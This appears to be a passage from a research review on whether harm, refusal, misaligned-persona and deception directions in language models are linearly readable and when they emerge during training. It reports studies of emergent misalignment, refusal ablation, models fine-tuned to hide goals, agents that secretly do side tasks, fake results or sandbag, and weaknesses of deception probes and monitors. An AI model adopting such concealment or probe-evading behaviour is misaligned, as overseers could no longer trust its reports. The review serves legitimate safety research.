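Harm is also readable before post-training. In base Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei's probes can separate harmful from harmless requests in their minimal pairs, and the error falls steadily as the models get larger. This supports reuse, although the pretraining text of recent models may include chat transcripts with refusals.

Refusal is less clear-cut. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in 2024 by comparing average activations just after the user's instruction for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the direction stopped refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues later separated this direction from one for harmfulness.

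Du and colleagues found that refusal directions differ between base and post-trained models. The post-trained model's direction could make the base model refuse, but the base model's direction had little effect on refusals after post-training. The simplified layer above offers an explanation, which nobody has tested directly. A base model that rarely refuses still distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, so comparing the two kinds of prompt gives something like v, the direction for harm. After post-training, the same comparison gives something closer to g, which the base model's later layers already turn into a refusal when someone adds it. On this reading, the feature-learning view is right that harmful requests activate a different direction after post-training, and the kernel view is right that this direction's effect on the output already existed in the base model.

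The harm and refusal directions are more distinct at some layers than at others. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between them peaks around layer 12 and then falls until they are almost at right angles by layer 27 of 32. However, both directions come from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, read at different tokens, so the labels don't separate harmful requests from refused ones. Zhao and colleagues did separate them, so their comparison is stronger evidence that harm and refusal are two concepts. Chua and colleagues saw the same structure in five model families, but all the models were instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from these results when the directions separated.

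A model may answer a harmful request even when a probe can detect the harm in its activations. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some layers to save computation. A linear probe at layer 16 detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 had classified the prompt as harmful. Skipping or restoring one later layer changed the outcome for seven combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 refusals stayed the same. The later layers thus affect whether the model acts on the harm signal, but most refusals don't depend on any single layer.

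In another example, Li and Harris replaced the layer-16 activation at the last token of a harmless request with the activation from a harmful one. The model began with something like a refusal, then carried on with the harmless task. This suggests that the activation in the middle of the network influences refusal but doesn't fully determine the response. Finding when each concept becomes readable during training therefore requires separate probes for harm and refusal at several layers, since a refusal probe might first succeed long after harm became readable.

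### Same refusals, different histories

If post-training reuses directions learned in pretraining, two models that behave alike could respond differently to the same further training. The kernel view predicts that this can happen, because the kernel K depends on gradients, which can differ between models with equal outputs.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that two models with similar refusal rates can respond differently to the same further training. The researchers took an OLMo-2 1B checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens and trained one copy on another 500 million tokens of web text and a second copy on the same amount of text about safety. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and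 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. The two also diverged under reinforcement learning on a task about greatest common divisors.

The safety text helped only when it came last, and its effect almost vanished when it made up a tiny share of all training so far. Lu and colleagues measured behaviour but trained no probes, so a difference in the harm direction is only one possible cause. The result fits both views, because a network that learns new features also starts from its old ones.

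In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen1.5 models trained on 1,000 harmful examples and then 1,000 safe ones with models trained only on the safe examples. After training, both groups gave almost no harmful answers on a standard test. The researchers then translated activations from the middle and later layers into the 20 most strongly indicated words and counted those that named a dangerous goal or method. The models first trained on harmful examples had slightly more of these words, and the largest average difference was 0.106 words, in the 4B model.

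These models also relapsed faster when they were exposed to harmful examples again. Safety training therefore changed their behavior without fully erasing the effects of earlier training, as one would expect if it mostly changes how the output uses existing features. Yang and colleagues' method reads words rather than a harm direction, so it doesn't show whether a linear probe would find the same difference.

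### One persona, several fine-tunes

Emergent misalignment gives a clearer test, because researchers can search for the relevant direction before they fine-tune. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

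*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that separate fine-tunes produce similar misalignment directions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, confirmed this for three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations shifted in directions with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

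Because the three versions had the same starting point, this agreement alone fits both views. For a more informative test, Nadaf looked for the persona before fine-tuning. He gave the unmodified model the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. He took the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas. On average, two areas shared 51% of these directions, compared with 0.08% expected by chance.

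Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results favour reuse, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in its training domain, so the removal may have blocked learning from the fine-tuning data altogether and not just generalisation beyond that domain.

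Two further results fit the idea that fine-tuning builds new links between existing features. Preventing weight updates from writing along the persona directions made almost no difference (26.6% versus 26.7%), although Nadaf trained fewer weight matrices in this test. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The misalignment may therefore also depend on other mechanisms, or removal may have been less effective at that stage.

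The kernel view fits less well. It treats the model as linear in its weights, so the effects of separate weight changes should add up. When Nadaf added the weight changes from four fine-tunes together, the model's preference for misaligned answers rose less than it had in three of the four individual fine-tunes. A model can evidently reuse old features even when its weights move too far for the linear approximation to hold.

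Nadaf found the persona in a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining created it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a clue in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterward, and could do so with both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The kernel view also implies that the original model helps determine the result, since the effect of fine-tuning on a new question depends on how much that question resembles the training examples inside the original model. However, the activations also reveal a question's topic, which could explain some of the predictive accuracy.

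### Gradual drift and sudden behaviour

Emergent misalignment can seem to appear suddenly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every 5 steps during 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. On average, the models had completed 93% of their learning on the code task before any misalignment appeared. The last checkpoint without misalignment was at step 8 in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 36 in a run of its base version.

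A gradual internal change could produce such a late start. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer begin at −8 and rise by 0.2 with each step. The probability is then 0.03% at the start, 1.8% at step 20, 12% at step 30 and 50% at step 40. A test with 100 answers per checkpoint would probably show no misaligned answers before step 15, even though the log-odds had been rising steadily.

Nadaf's measurements support an early start. He used only the gradient at the starting weights to calculate how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers on each group of prompts. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he later measured, and the relationship was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375. But the predictions mostly identified prompts on which any fine-tuning would change the answers. The effects of the insecure code and the security-course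 version differed by only about 7% of the effect they shared, and a first step on harmless chat shifted the model's preference even further towards misaligned answers.

Researchers reported in 2025 that representations changed abruptly at the onset of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no such change that reliably predicted the onset. In the same experiments, the apparent, almost immediate recovery from misalignment after a few good examples depended largely on differences in response length. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a new direction, especially when the datasets differ in more than moral content.

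In the most detailed follow-up, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters drifted along seven fixed directions for alignment-related traits. One combination of the seven directions accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the drift. Their monitors detected misalignment with an AUROC of 0.989 on 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets. Harmless fine-tuning could also cause a large drift, so the size of the drift alone did not reliably indicate misalignment, but the pattern across all seven traits still separated dangerous runs from harmless ones.

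The success of fixed directions supports reuse, but fixed directions can't reveal a new one that forms outside them. Researchers could check for new directions by running two probes at every post-training checkpoint, one trained on the base model and kept fixed, and one retrained each time. If both improve together, post-training is strengthening an old direction, but if only the retrained probe improves, the model has started to represent the concept in a new way. Long reinforcement learning runs would be the best setting for this test.

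## Does deception become a linear direction?

Linear probes often separate deceptive responses from honest ones in finished models, but it is rarely clear that they detect deception itself. A probe may detect that a statement is false, that it contradicts what the model believes, that someone told the model to lie, or that the model intends to mislead. These properties usually occur together in probe training data, and many probes fail on tests that separate them. No published study appears to have followed a deception probe through the checkpoints of a pretraining run, so it is unknown when in training these probes begin to work.

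### Four properties that tend to coincide

The table gives cases in which the four properties come apart.

| Case | False | Contradicts belief | Told to lie | Intends to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats an error it learned in training | yes | no | no | no |
| A model plays a conspiracy theorist and denies the Moon landing | yes | yes | no | no |
| Researchers tell a model to lie, then insert a true fact as its response | no | no | yes | no |
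| An agent fails to download a file and invents its contents | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Alice says she saw Jim in the cafeteria, which is true, but knows he has left | no | no | no | yes |

In the last case, from *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Bob has asked where Jim is, and Alice wants him to conclude that Jim is still in the cafeteria. A probe for false statements would miss this deception. The entries for the conspiracy theorist are debatable, because a model in that role may not hold the belief it seems to contradict.

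We can use what training rewards to infer a rough order in which the four become readable. Pretraining rewards tracking falsehood if false statements cluster, as they do in Ravfogel and colleagues' model. But a language model has to learn the facts first, so falsehood should become readable slowly.

An instruction to lie should become readable much earlier. It is written in the prompt, a single word such as "dishonest" is nearly enough to identify it, and it changes much of the text that follows. Pretraining text contains some such instructions, for example in plays and role-playing forums, and post-training rewards following instructions in general.

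A contradiction between belief and assertion depends on both, so a layer has to compare them before a linear probe can read it. In pretraining, this comparison helps a model predict stories in which a character's lie has consequences later in the plot. Tracking the model's own beliefs helps much less, because other people wrote the text and what comes next doesn't depend on whether the model agrees. A direction for "this contradicts what I believe" would become useful mainly when developers train a model on its own responses, for example by rewarding honest ones.

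The same goes for intent. Tracking whether a character means to mislead helps a model predict detective fiction and reports of fraud, though such passages are fairly rare. A direction for the model's own intent would most likely come from reinforcement learning in which misleading a user or a grader increases reward. This direction would then be the last of the four to appear, unless the model reuses one it already has for deceptive characters.

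### Training a probe on an instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their main probe on pairs of prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They inserted the same true fact as the model's response to both. They left out the last five tokens, so the training data included the activations for something like "The blue whale is the" but not for the rest of the claim. The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, trained to predict which prompt had come before the fact.

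This probe also worked on responses the models wrote themselves, such as those concealing insider trading, but its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate was lower than the original paper reported. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. By the bell-curve formula, 73.2% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98, which is consistent with the original AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

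In the probe's training data, the same true fact is inserted after both prompts, so no example contains a lie and the labels record only which prompt the model received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such probes capture an intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts.

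That result shows that the prompts matter most, but a probe that only detected deceptive instructions would produce it too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* includes a control in which the inserted responses made no claim that could be false. Probes still separated the two instructions with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and new examples. A probe can therefore score high on instruction labels even when the responses contain no lies.

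Natarajan and colleagues also found that no single prompt pair worked well across all ten deception datasets. The original pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. On a dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know, the original pair scored 0.374 and a pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained directly on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so deception was almost perfectly readable within most datasets. But the direction differed between datasets, either because models represent kinds of deception differently or because each dataset has its own shortcuts.

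### Honesty or obedience?

A probe trained to detect deception may instead detect whether the model is obeying its instructions, because models usually both obey and tell the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer "(13)" then breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer "[11]" follows it.

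In another test, they asked models to adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared each persona's false answers with the true answers the same model gives as an ordinary assistant. At first, each answer followed its own prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. They then placed both answers after the persona prompt, so a probe could distinguish them only by the answers themselves. The table gives AUROCs for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranks incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not.

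| What the probe's training data contrasts | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
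| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe whose training data include questions where the model is told to give the wrong answer, so obeying means answering falsely. Its perfect score on the obedience test is expected because von Klinski and colleagues built the training data to keep the probe from using obedience as a shortcut for truth. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no personas. It suggests that Llama has a direction that distinguishes true answers from false ones while it plays a role, and that the other training sets led probes to different directions.

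This still doesn't show that the probe reads belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief, and they kept only questions on which that belief was correct. On those questions, "false" and "contradicts the assistant's belief" label the same statements. Separating the two would require questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

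### When one set of labels fits two concepts

*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines this problem in its purest form. A model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the other number. There are four possible cases:

| Case | Who asks | True number | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| B | Ally | 1 | 1 |
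| C | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| D | Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on cases A and B, where the model answers honestly, with labels 0 and 1. A researcher who wanted a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels, and would therefore get the same probe. More examples from allies would not help distinguish truth from the prescribed answer.

Now apply the probe to cases C and D. If it happens to follow the truth, it scores D above C, and its AUROC as a truth probe is 1. If it follows the prescribed answer, it scores C above D, and the AUROC is 0. In general, the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so switching from one label to the other swaps the positive and negative examples. For any probe,

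AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

An AUROC of 0.01 for truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.99 for the prescribed answer. The paper calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing.

Training on all four cases fixes this. The truth labels are then 0, 1, 0, 1 and the labels for the prescribed answer are 0, 1, 1, 0, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer gets C and D wrong. A probe that also uses the asker's role still can't get all four right, because the truth label is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the role, and a linear probe can't compute XOR from those two alone.

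In the experiment, reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, truth probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. Probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so different labels may not explain the whole improvement.

The prompt stated the secret number, so the successful probe may have read a retained copy of it. In a further test of this possibility, an instructed version of Gemma had to work out the number from a comparison of two queues. Probes trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at deeper layers, whereas the stated number was readable by layer 4. The model had therefore computed the number before the probe could read it. But this version lied to rivals only part of the time,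 and reinforcement learning never produced a model that lied reliably on this task.

The argument matters for reports that truth representations vanish when models face pressure to deceive. Taufeeque and colleagues, whom *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites, found that the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, close to Natarajan and colleagues' 0.374. Reversing the probe's sign would raise either score to about 0.62, so these results don't show that the information is gone. The probe may have followed something else all along. *The Truth Was Never Gone* doesn't show that aliasing caused either result, and its argument is little help in interpreting a score near 0.5, which could mean that the information has disappeared or that its direction has changed.

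The same ambiguity affects *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged statements as true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's answers were right 97% of the time under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. In all three conditions, linear probes could predict the answer the model had been instructed to give. Long and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the facts when it lies and only changes its choice of answer in later layers.

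That may be right, but the labels can't establish it. Under the deceptive instruction, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a linear probe for one gives a probe for the other. High accuracy could mean the model retains the facts, has already chosen its answer, or both. Long and colleagues also found that the deceptive instruction changed Llama's activations most sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the truthful and neutral instructions gave similar activations. Some of that change could simply reflect the instruction to be dishonest.

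### Lying without an instruction

A model in use will rarely be told explicitly to lie, so a useful probe has to work without such an instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both cases, the prompt stated a fact and a user asked about it. The instructed version told the model to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out. The spontaneous version only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had.

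The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for chance. They overlap substantially but are far from identical. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached only 0.918 on spontaneous deception.

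Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so probes trained on it are more general. Simple geometry could also explain the asymmetry. If examples vary equally in all directions and each probe follows the difference between the class averages, a cosine of 0.5 between the probes halves the gap between classes when either probe is transferred, but the gaps can start at different sizes. Within the spontaneous setting, the AUROC was 0.98, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9 standard deviations. The instructed probe made no errors, so this example assumes a gap of 9. Halving the gaps gives 1.45 and 4.5, or AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.999. This reproduces the asymmetry without assuming that either probe is more general, but the predicted 0.85 for the weaker probe is below the actual 0.918.

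Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty also transferred well from spontaneous to instructed deception, but poorly in the other direction. Those trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer, even a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.60. The probe may therefore detect a misleading answer as the model writes it, rather than an earlier plan to mislead.

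Training can also teach a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and checked that the models stated the belief in their written reasoning. The AUROC of the instruction-trained probe fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. With an AUROC of 0.75, a better threshold should have raised balanced accuracy above 0.52, so some of the failure was probably due to a shift in the probe's scores. The probe also did poorly when the original model was only prompted to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning was not the only cause.

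In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used far more data and got better results on seven types of these fine-tuned models. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods (statements the model believes to be false) rather than intent. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, and in nearly all of them the text itself establishes what is true. In most, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". All four combinations of answer and reply occur, so a probe can't rely on the reply alone.

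They tested the probes on agents that secretly carried out a second task while doing what the user had asked. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

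Some of these probes are far from linear, and the most flexible is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers. On the larger models, linear probes averaged over several layers usually scored within 0.05 of the transformer probe, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 and the transformer probe scored 0.98. The inserted question may also make deception easier to read linearly, because it prompts the model to compare what it did with what it is about to say. A probe after the question can then read the result of a comparison the model might not otherwise have made.

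Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested lies that no reader could detect from the transcript. For example, two fine-tuned models might deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them has it. The transformer probe had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight such models, but 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately did badly at maths. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the falsehood worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908, so the probe found little that wasn't already in the model's output probabilities.

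One of the eight models favours a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but only when its prompt says the user is a business customer. The probe detected the model's denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt described a free user, the AUROC for the same denial was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the model may not "believe" it has the goal when dealing with free users. If so, even whether the denial counts as deceptive depends on the persona, as with the flat-earther.

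### Signals over a long task

Agents that work through many steps often deceive by hiding a failure. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks with a broken tool or a missing file, then tried to predict from its activations whether it would admit the problem or fake a result. They used only activations from steps before the model committed to either. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.894, and one that ignored the last seven of those steps reached 0.904.

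Early in the task, the same kind of detector did barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.512 after one step. This rose to 0.800 after ten. The signal could reflect a growing intention to deceive or how the run was going, for instance whether the model had begun to guess. Part of the rise may come from using a detector trained on later activations.

The detector compares new activations with stored honest and deceptive examples through a learned kernel, so its success doesn't show that deception is linearly readable. Li and colleagues' steering result is closer to evidence of a linear direction, because adding the average difference between honest and deceptive runs to the activations turned 56% of selected deceptive runs into honest ones.

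*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes on long tasks, but not on the model that did the tasks. Gemini models did the work, and the researchers recorded the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM's activations can reflect Gemini's beliefs or intent only as far as GLM could infer them from the text. The probe may just detect that a report contradicts earlier parts of the transcript.

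The probe also has a practical weakness despite its high AUROC. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs, and at 2% it caught 56.8%. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15).

### How to date deception

An appendix to *The Truth Was Never Gone* comes closest to measuring when deception becomes linearly readable during training. It follows a truth probe through three reinforcement learning runs of Llama-3.1-8B, with 36 to 41 checkpoints per run. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies kept an AUROC of 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time, then collapsed towards 0. In the middle layers, truth stayed readable throughout, with AUROCs of 0.86 or higher. These results show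 when an ambiguous truth probe failed at one layer, but they don't show when anything like deception became readable.

For pretraining, the experiment should use prewritten stories, because early checkpoints can't follow instructions or lie on purpose. Each story would specify the answers to five yes-or-no questions: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether they assert it, whether someone told them to lie, and whether they want to mislead the listener. If all 32 resulting versions are equally common, a probe that detects only one of the four properties in the opening table scores 0.5 on each of the other three. Every story should also include an honest and a dishonest character, with the label depending on which of them speaks, so that a probe can't predict the label from word counts.

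Researchers would then train a linear probe for each property at every checkpoint, including the untrained network, and test it on new stories. The theories suggest that the instruction and the wish to mislead should become readable first, because the story states them. Falsehood and contradiction should become readable later, because the model has to compare two pieces of information to detect them. A probe for deception as a whole may seem to work early when it is detecting only the wish to mislead, so researchers would also need to plot its score separately for speakers who have that wish.

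A fixed probe trained on the final model should be run alongside the retrained probes, as in the test proposed for post-training, because retraining alone can create apparent changes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes retrained for each of 14 wordings of an instruction had AUROCs on rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, even though the model's weights were identical. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across the same 14 wordings.

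This would show when a model starts to represent deception by *characters*. To study the model's own deception, researchers would have to collect new responses at each post-training checkpoint, after checking that the model knows the answer when it has no reason to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) suggests this is feasible. It trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with rewards for either honesty or a company's preferred outcome, and their scores on a measure of knowledge about customers' entitlements stayed between 0.67 and 0.73. Finding enough lies at early checkpoints would be harder. If a model deceives in 1% of its responses, collecting 500 deceptive examples takes about 50,000 responses per checkpoint.
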